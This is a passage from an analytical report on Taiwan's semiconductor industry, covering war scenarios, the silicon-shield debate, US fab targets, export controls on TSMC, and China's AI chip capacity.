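The 2026 update covers five scenarios, from reconciliation to war. In the war scenario, Taiwan's economy shrinks 40 percent in the first year, South Korea's 23 percent, China's 11 percent and America's 6.6 percent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*. Extrapolating from a 2016 RAND Corporation study, Cancian estimates that a severe year-long war would reduce world GDP by up to 15 percent.

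None of these figures covers AI alone. According to Epoch AI, spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, or close to 1 percent of world GDP. A complete halt in Taiwan's output would block much of that spending, because a data center is of little use without accelerators. The studies from 2022 and early 2024 came before most of this spending, so they probably understate the effect on the United States.

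### Who would gain

China's chipmakers would gain relative to American chip designers, because Huawei's chips are made in mainland China. Epoch AI puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at about a tenth and the American share at roughly seven times that. If Huawei kept adding 3 percent of the computing power the world would normally add in a year, and all of it stayed in China, China's stock would grow nearly 50 percent in that year. The American stock would stay about the same, so the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would fall to about 5 to 1.

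China would still be far behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese chipmakers also need foreign machines, parts and memory, which sanctions could cut off. With its economy 11 percent smaller, China would also have less money for data centers.

A quarantine might suit China better. Chinese ships could let trade with the mainland through while holding up chips bound for other countries, a possibility Cancian's scenarios include. American export controls would still bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Huawei, but Chinese makers of cars, phones and appliances would have an advantage over foreign competitors that could not get Taiwanese chips.

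If war did not reach South Korea, Samsung and Intel would gain as the only large makers of leading-edge chips outside Taiwan. Cloud companies could charge more for the computing power they already own. Nvidia would lose most of its supply, and makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would lose most of their customers, because HBM is hard to sell without processors to put beside it.

### Stockpiles, spare capacity and second sources

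Taiwan could give its fabs more time by storing more fuel. In a CSIS scenario with no ships arriving, and with larger reserves and other preparations than in the standard case, Taiwan still had 80 percent of its normal electricity in the eighth week. In a separate scenario with more gas and less coal and nuclear power, it had 20 percent by then. More gas storage requires new terminals, which have met local protests, according to SETN.

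Other proposals would reduce the need for imported gas. Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns of a non-military energy blockade in 2028 or 2029. SETN reports that he recommends diesel generation in northern Taiwan, renewable power in the south, and more batteries and nuclear power. Diesel makes sense as a backup because the island stores months of oil. Defense News (2025) lists spare transformers and turbines among other supplies worth stockpiling. Cancian recommends putting gas tankers under contract before a crisis, because commercial shipping companies would refuse the risk.

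AI companies could stockpile chips, but finished accelerators are expensive and soon out of date. A reserve of 1.5 million Blackwell accelerators would cost about $50 billion. The processor dies for them would cost only about $1.1 billion and can be stored for years. Buyers would also need $6.5 billion of memory, but could get most of it later if South Korea was still shipping it.

A reserve of dies would help only if it were stored outside Taiwan, near a plant that can package them. TSMC would also have to make an extra 60,000 wafers when it already has more orders than it can fill. The practical time to build the reserve would be when demand falls and TSMC has spare wafers, though buyers would then be least interested in paying for them.

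Keeping spare packaging lines for an emergency would cost less than keeping spare fabs. Amkor's whole packaging project in Arizona costs about a third as much as one TSMC fab there, and no company would want to leave a fab idle. If the US government paid for extra packaging lines, the United States could turn the wafers Phoenix already makes into accelerators in an emergency. This would raise American replacement capacity faster than building another fab.

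A second source takes the most preparation. A designer would have to keep a version of its accelerator ready for Samsung's or Intel's process and place small orders so that the foundry knew how to make it. Customers have little reason to pay for this while TSMC's chips are better. Governments could subsidize one such design for much less than a fab costs, but the design would protect AI supply only if the second foundry also had spare capacity, and Intel's 18A lines currently have very little.

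## How chip dependence shapes bargaining between Washington, Taipei and Beijing

Many Taiwanese believe that their fabs help protect the island from attack because losing them would do enormous damage. The journalist Craig Addison named this idea the "silicon shield" in 2000, as Denny Roy of the East-West Center recounts in Asia Times. Addison expected the United States to defend Taiwan's factories as it had defended Kuwait's oil in 1991. In later versions of the idea, Beijing would also hold back, because China gets about a third of its chips from Taiwan.

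The argument has four premises:

- No other country could replace Taiwan's fabs within a few years.
- A war would stop them.
- The loss would hurt China enough to deter Beijing from attacking.
- The loss would hurt the United States enough to commit Washington to Taiwan's defense.

There is good evidence that Taiwan's fabs are hard to replace and would stop in a war. American plants could replace perhaps 5–10 percent of the lost accelerators in 2028, and fabs that survived the fighting would still lack foreign parts, materials and engineers. A partial quarantine, short of war, could instead leave the fabs running and let chips reach the mainland. Most of the debate is about how Beijing and Washington would react.

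### Would the loss deter Beijing?

Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, argue that TSMC's foreign suppliers deter China more than TSMC itself does. The fabs need Dutch machines, German mirrors, American software and Japanese chemicals. If they needed only Taiwanese inputs, China could seize them, run them and jump to the leading edge, which would give it a reason to invade. ASML and TSMC can also reportedly disable the EUV machines remotely. In 2022, after American writers had suggested destroying the fabs if China invaded, Taiwan's intelligence chief, Chen Ming-tong, told legislators this was unnecessary because TSMC could not produce chips without the rest of the world.

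This is a good answer to the claim that China could capture the industry, but not to the worry that China might want to stop the fabs so that America loses them. Not everyone in Beijing sees dependence as a reason for restraint, either. In 2022 Chen Wenling, the chief economist of a state-backed Chinese think tank, said that China must seize TSMC if the United States imposed sanctions like those on Russia, though this was one economist's opinion and not government policy.

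Other critics think chips matter little to Beijing compared with politics. Roy notes that many observers in the early 1980s expected China to let Britain keep running Hong Kong because the city made money. China took it back anyway, and later put political control ahead of the city's economy. Templeman (2026), in *Thinking through America's baseline priorities on Taiwan*, writes that the Communist Party sees Taiwan mainly as a question of sovereignty and of its own right to rule, and that a formal declaration of independence would be a cause for war, whatever the consequences.

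But Templeman also gives evidence that economic interests restrain Beijing. The Chinese Communist Party has tolerated Taiwan's autonomy since 1979 partly because good relations with the United States opened world markets to China, which had a trade surplus of $1.2 trillion in 2025. Chips are therefore only part of what China would lose in a conflict over Taiwan.

A simple inequality helps to separate these arguments. Beijing has a reason to attack if

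V > C + S − D

where V is the value it puts on controlling Taiwan, C is the cost of a war apart from chips, S is the cost to China of losing Taiwanese chips, and D is what China gains by depriving the United States of them. The shield works only if S is larger than D. Even then, it changes Beijing's decision only if V is higher than C but lower than C + S − D.

Roy and Templeman write mostly about V, which could outweigh any loss if Taiwan seemed about to separate for good. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, focus more on S and D. American export controls already keep the best Taiwanese chips out of China, so China has less to lose, while American AI companies depend on those chips more than ever.

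No one outside the Chinese leadership knows V, and the leadership has reason to exaggerate it. The shield probably helps a little, but Taiwan would be reckless to rely on it in a crisis over independence.

### Would it commit Washington?

The United States protected Taiwan long before the island made advanced chips. For this reason, an opinion column in the Taipei Times (2025) calls the "silicon shield", the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects it, a myth. Templeman lists four grounds for American support: Taiwan's location between Japan and the Philippines, its value as a sign that American commitments can be trusted, its economy, and its democracy. About a fifth of world trade passes through the waters around Taiwan.

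President Trump has said less about these other reasons than earlier presidents did, and has accused Taiwan of stealing America's chip business. But his administration's National Security Strategy of late 2025 says Taiwan matters partly because of semiconductors and mostly because of its position in the Pacific, which is fairly strong evidence that Washington cares about more than Taiwan's chip factories.

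Even so, AI has made the chip argument more prominent. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) describes Taiwan as the factory floor for American leadership in AI, which the United States can't let its main rival control. Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in November 2026 that America needs Taiwan to win its technology race with China, according to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). The State Department replied that Taiwan was America's fourth-largest trading partner, up from seventh in 2024, and welcomed TSMC's plan to build more in Arizona, an investment that reduces the American dependence Lin had stressed.

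Dependence on the fabs could also be a reason to avoid war. Brookings' *A strategy for staying out* estimates that a war over Taiwan could kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people on each side and cost the world economy tens of trillions of dollars. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) warns Americans not to let chips pull them into such a war.

The shield has a logical weakness, because if a war would stop the fabs, American forces could not save the chip supply by joining it. Chips give Washington a strong reason to prevent a war, but a much weaker one to fight once it has started. The decision to fight would then depend on Washington's other reasons for supporting Taiwan. Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's policy chief, said in 2023 that the United States should destroy TSMC's fabs if China took the island.

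Dependence also leads customers to look for alternatives. Ketagalan Media's *From King Cotton to Managed Diffusion* (2026) compares Taiwan to the American South in the Civil War. The Confederacy expected Britain to intervene because British mills needed its cotton, but Britain stayed out and bought more from India and Egypt. Taiwan's position is stronger than the Confederacy's was because replacing a fab takes far longer than planting cotton, but Taiwan's customers have also started looking for other suppliers.

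### Half, then 40 percent

Since September 2025, American officials have asked for several different shares of chip production, often without making clear what the percentage referred to.

| Figure | Who and when | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Lutnick, September 2025 | Chips used in the United States |
| 40% | Lutnick, January 2026 | Taiwan's chip supply chain |
| 50% | Trump, July 2026 | "The chip market" |
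| Under 2%, rising to 40% and then 50% | Lutnick, December 2026 | Cutting-edge chips used in the United States |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called for a "50-50 split". The Taipei Times explained this as making half of the chips America uses in the United States, but many people took it to mean moving half of Taiwan's production there. Lutnick linked the request to "some kind of security guarantee", according to Ars Technica's *Taiwan rejects Trump's demand to shift 50% of chip manufacturing into US* (2025). He argued that America could not protect Taiwan while depending on it for nearly all its chips.

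Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who led Taiwan's trade talks, said her team had never agreed to a split and would not. The economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said an even split was impossible because TSMC was then planning six fabs in America and building ten in Taiwan, with more to come.

When the two sides signed their investment agreement in January 2026, Lutnick told CNBC that the aim was to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's supply chain to America by the end of Trump's term in January 2029. Cheng again called this impossible, according to Focus Taiwan's *Moving 40% of Taiwan chip production to U.S. 'impossible'* (2026). Cheng said Taiwanese companies could expand in America only after they had built plants at home and shown they could mass-produce there.

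Other sources define the 40 percent differently. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) treats it as a share of American demand for advanced chips, while Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan rejects possibility of transferring 40 percent of the island's semiconductor capacity* treats it as America's share of leading-edge manufacturing. Trump's version is vaguer. Focus Taiwan reports that in July 2026 he predicted the United States would have 50 percent of the chip market by the time he leaves office, while *Trump Predicts US Will Return to Dominate Global Chip Production* gives the figure as 40 to 60 percent of the world's chips.

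Whether the target is realistic depends on how it is defined. If world supply of advanced wafers grows 20 percent a year, it will reach about 6.6 million in 2028. The first two Phoenix fabs could make 600,000 of them. Intel's current capacity would add 180,000, and Samsung's Texas fab perhaps 120,000, for a total of 900,000.

| If the target is 40% of | American wafers needed in 2028 |
|---|---|
| US use, at a quarter of world supply | 660,000 |
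| US use, at half of world supply | 1.3 million |
| Taiwan's output, at 61% of world supply | 1.6 million |
| World output | 2.6 million |

The first row uses the Commerce Department's estimate that the United States consumes about a quarter of all chips. Its share of advanced chips is probably higher, because most AI accelerators go to American data centers. American production might therefore reach 40 percent of the country's own use by early 2029, but it has no realistic chance of reaching 40 percent of Taiwan's output or the world's.

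Lien Hsien-ming, an economist who runs a research institute in Taipei, expects less than 15 percent of TSMC's advanced production to be in America by 2029, according to Focus Taiwan's *Less than 15% of TSMC advanced processes in U.S. by 2029* (2026). The capacity figures above put the American share at about 13 percent, if TSMC makes nearly all of Taiwan's advanced wafers.

Lutnick used the easiest version of the target at the Arizona groundbreaking on December 4, 2026. He said American fabs had supplied under 2 percent of the country's cutting-edge chips at the start of Trump's term and would eventually supply 40 percent and then 50, according to China Money Network's *Trump Puts Lutnick onstage as China Chip Controversy Shadows TSMC Groundbreaking* (2026). EconoTimes' *Lutnick Says U.S. Chip Output Will Cover Half of Domestic Demand* (2026) omits "cutting-edge", but the figure of under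 2 percent can't be right for all chips, because Lutnick's department puts that domestic share at about 10 percent.

The starting figure is plausible, because TSMC's first Phoenix fab had only just opened in January 2025. At planned capacity, that fab alone would supply between an eighth and a quarter of America's advanced chips. Much of the increase since then therefore comes from a fab TSMC started building in 2021. By early 2029, TSMC will also have been making 4- and 3-nanometer chips for six years or more. If "cutting-edge" means the newest processes then, the American share will be far below 40 percent.

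### Whether American fabs weaken the shield

Both of Taiwan's main parties oppose moving half the industry, but they disagree about the investments TSMC has already made. Politicians from the opposition Kuomintang (KMT), which favors closer ties with China, say the government gave in to American pressure and that TSMC will become "USMC". Former president Ma Ying-jeou accused the government of selling TSMC as a "protection fee", and some in the party want TSMC to suspend its American investments. The government replies that Taiwan will remain the center of production. In July, Kung was asked whether TSMC's investment in Arizona weakened the silicon shield, and he pointed to the 16 plants the company had announced in Taiwan.

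Beijing's criticism resembles the KMT's, and Beijing gains if Taiwanese voters conclude that America wants only their factories. Chen Binhua, a spokesperson for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, called TSMC's American investment a "token of allegiance" to Washington, according to Global Times' *Taiwan island's DPP authorities assists US in seizing the island's competitive industries* (2026). Roy quotes advice from another Global Times article that Taiwan integrate with the mainland's chip industry instead.

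Pham and Scholten think that America would be less willing to defend Taiwan if it could make its own chips. The politician Vivek Ramaswamy went further in 2023, when he suggested that America could abandon the island once it no longer needed its chips. Pham and Scholten accept some American fabs, including in Arizona, as a hedge, as long as the supply chain stays spread across allied countries. They oppose trying to copy the whole chain in the United States.

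The more reasonable part of Lutnick's argument is that American fabs could also make an attack less attractive. The less Washington depends on Taiwan, the less Beijing gains by cutting off the chip supply, so D in the inequality falls. With its own chips, the United States could also endure a long blockade better, which would make its threat to intervene more believable.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warn, however, that while the United States is reducing its dependence on Taiwan's chip industry, Beijing has an incentive to act before a stoppage becomes less damaging to American AI. They doubt that the United States can become meaningfully independent of that industry before 2030.

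For now these effects are small, because America still depends heavily on Taiwan. The Stimson Center expects American demand for chips to grow faster than American production. The pressure to move production may do more harm than the new fabs. The center reports that this pressure has reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States, and Templeman finds that people who doubt American help are much less willing to support higher defense spending or longer conscription. If Taiwan spent less on defense, it would be easier to attack, regardless of where TSMC makes its chips.

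### How Washington controls what TSMC sells

American export law can apply to chips made in Taiwan because of the machines used to make them. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad can fall under US law if its production used certain American technology, software or equipment. Every advanced fab uses machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, so in practice the rule can cover every advanced chip.

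Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip in Shanghai and orders it from TSMC in Taiwan. Although no American company is involved, TSMC must check whether the order needs an American license. Almost any chip for Huawei has needed one since 2020. Chips for other Chinese companies need one if they exceed a performance limit. Since 2023 that limit has been a score of 4,800 on a scale where Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, with lower limits for some smaller chips. Washington normally refuses these licenses for the most powerful chips.

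TSMC complies with US export controls because the US government could cut it off from American machines, parts and software. The US also has this power over TSMC's fab in Nanjing, in eastern China, which makes older types of chips. Since the end of 2025, TSMC has needed an annual US license to bring American equipment there.

A foundry can easily refuse an order from Huawei, but it is harder to tell whether another customer is ordering for Huawei. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights opened a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a die made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. TSMC traced the design to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, then stopped shipments and told the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

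Outside researchers estimate that TSMC made between 2 and 3 million of these dies. Huawei's next accelerator, the 910C, uses two, so they were enough for 1 to 1.5 million accelerators. Each has about 80 percent of an H100's computing power, so together they would equal roughly 0.8–1.2 million H100s. Huawei sold about 135,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, so the dies were enough for about two years of sales at that rate. Some of the accelerators that appear to be Chinese-made in 2024 and 2025 therefore used dies made by Taiwan's TSMC.

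The order was small for a foundry of TSMC's size. A wafer holds about 80 dies the size of Huawei's. If three quarters of them worked, the order would take 33,000 to 50,000 wafers, less than a week of the world's supply of advanced wafers in 2025. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of more than $1 billion.

Washington responded in January 2025 with a rule that puts the burden of proof on the foundry. It presumes that any logic chip made at 16 nanometers or below is a restricted AI chip, unless one of these conditions holds:

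- The designer is on an approved list or meets the conditions for trusted companies.
- The foundry packages the chip itself outside China and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company confirms the same.

A large phone processor has around 20 billion transistors and an H100 has 80 billion, so the transistor limit separates most consumer chips from accelerators. Regulators count the transistors in the finished package because a designer could otherwise split an accelerator into several small dies. Foundries must also report on their checks of some newer customers. A buyer could still lie about its identity, but it would now have to deceive a packaging company as well or get a large chip past the transistor count.

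### Taiwan's own export controls

Taiwan requires licenses for sensitive exports under its Foreign Trade Act and keeps a list of foreign companies to which such exports need special permission. It added Huawei and SMIC to this list in June 2025, almost five years after American rules stopped TSMC's sales to Huawei. The listing made Taiwan's policy clearer and gave its prosecutors a rule to enforce, but it probably changed few shipments of advanced chips. It mattered more for materials, equipment and help with building factories.

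Taiwan has openly used chip exports as diplomatic leverage at least once. In September 2025 it announced that it would require approval for exports of 47 products, including chips, to South Africa, because South Africa was pressing Taiwan to move its representative office out of the capital. Two days later it suspended the measure while the two sides talked. South Africa buys few advanced chips from Taiwan, so the restriction was mostly a signal.

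Taiwan can't easily use the same threat against larger countries. Cutting off the United States would hurt Taiwan's protector and largest customer, and TSMC cannot run without American equipment. Cutting off China would weaken the shield and invite retaliation. China supplies nearly all the world's gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips, and its germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024, according to the Stimson Center.

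In practice, Taiwan gets more from chips by offering cooperation. In January 2026 it traded investment for lower tariffs and endorsed Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing chip supply chains. The State Department lists 25 signatories, including Greece and Qatar, but classes Taiwan as a "non-signatory participant", although Taiwan makes the chips the group most depends on.

### Why limits on AI computing can work

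Governments can limit AI computing more easily than most technologies because few companies can make the hardware. Nearly every accelerator depends on TSMC and one of three memory makers. A government that can give orders to those companies can decide who gets new chips and use the companies' records to estimate how many exist.

Control over chips weakens once they are sold. It is much easier for TSMC to check its few hundred customers than for inspectors to follow millions of accelerators through resellers and data centers. According to China Money Network, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on December 3, 2026, about advanced chips smuggled to China, and prosecutors are investigating possible smuggling cases with Nvidia as a witness.

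Chinese AI companies have also used Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting them in data centers abroad, which the older export rules mostly allowed. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that if the Chinese AI company Moonshot lost this access completely, it would need a year or more between major models, twice as long as now. The rule has the same weakness as the foundry checks because it depends on data-center operators to know their customers, and there are far more companies to watch.

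Moving fabs to Arizona would make American limits easier to enforce, because Washington could inspect the plants directly instead of relying on Taiwan's cooperation. It would help less with an international agreement, because other countries might not trust the United States to count its own chips and would lose the outside check that production in Taiwan now provides. If Samsung and Intel also made accelerators in volume, inspectors would have more plants to cover, but still only a handful.

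Chinese self-sufficiency would be a much bigger change. American law can't stop a Chinese fab that uses Chinese machines, so any limit on its output would need Beijing's consent and a way to verify compliance. Pham and Scholten argue that broad export controls bring self-sufficiency closer by giving China a strong reason to replace foreign suppliers. They prefer narrower controls with published conditions for lifting them. But China was already trying to build its own chip industry before the controls, and its AI companies are slowed now by the lack of advanced chips they can't buy. The controls probably have both effects, and which is larger depends on how soon China can make EUV machines. Pham and Scholten cite estimates of 2030 at the earliest.

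### What China can make

China's output of AI chips is still small. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C accelerators in 2026, or roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents. That would be about 1.5 percent of worldwide sales if sales follow their recent trend. Pham and Scholten put China's share of the world's high-end AI computing power at 15 percent, but that figure covers computing power in use, much of which comes from imported Nvidia chips.

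Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's limited manufacturing capacity a more immediate problem for China than chip design. One analyst estimate put that capacity at about 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, or a seventh of the world's advanced supply. A SMIC wafer is worth less than a TSMC wafer, however, because SMIC's process is older and its yields are lower. The newest version of its process packs transistors more densely but remains well behind foreign rivals in energy efficiency, according to Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*.

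Huawei now expects its Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of plan, according to a Chinese state media report, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread from manufacturing to AI* (Ma, 2026). At the event where it announced the new date, the company also admitted that it can't meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). A faster schedule for new designs won't help much until SMIC can make more of the chips.

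### Weapons

American weapons rely heavily on Taiwanese chips, but losing the supply would not immediately stop US forces from fighting. Asia Times gives production times of 18 months for an F-35 fighter, two years for a Tomahawk missile and five years for a destroyer. A shortage would therefore affect new equipment months or years later, not the ships and aircraft already in service.

In a long war, however, factories would have to replace spent missiles without Taiwanese chips. In war games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies published in 2023, the United States used up its long-range anti-ship missiles within about a week.

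The Pentagon could solve much of this problem with a stockpile. If a missile needs ten advanced dies of 100 square millimeters, and one wafer yields about 580 working dies, 20 wafers would supply more than 1,000 missiles. Many military chips also use older processes that American fabs can run. Stockpiling is harder when a weapon needs many different chips, some of them out of production, but the quantities are tiny compared with those for AI. Military AI that runs in large data centers is harder to protect because it needs the same accelerators that everyone else uses.

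### Does the AI race make war more likely?

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe how the AI race could push China toward war. Chinese leaders might believe that the United States is close to an AI system that would give it a lasting military and economic advantage. If they also thought China could not catch up, stopping Taiwan's fabs would be one way to slow the United States. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note that Xi Jinping has told the Chinese military to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027, around the time some AI executives expect such systems.

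Stopping the fabs would gain China less than this argument suggests. A year without Taiwanese chips would cut America's lead over China in AI computing power only from about 7:1 to 5:1, and a second year would cut it to just under 4:1. China would still be behind, and it would have suffered a war and a deep recession to narrow the gap. American companies would also keep the chips they already had, so an attack might come too late to prevent the breakthrough Beijing feared.

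China also has less drastic ways to narrow the gap. It can build more of its own chips, restrict exports of rare earths, smuggle accelerators or bargain for them. Beijing has so far used these methods in response to the severe chip controls it has faced since October 2022. By mid-2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, according to Pham and Scholten.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to matter most to Beijing, and say its leaders may not believe the more dramatic forecasts about AI. Templeman also finds little evidence that Xi is more impatient over Taiwan than earlier Chinese leaders were. The AI race is therefore unlikely to cause a war on its own. It is more dangerous during a political crisis, when Chinese leaders already considering force might see the damage to American AI as another reason to use it. That reason will be strongest over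 the next few years, while American AI still depends on Taiwan for nearly all its new chips.
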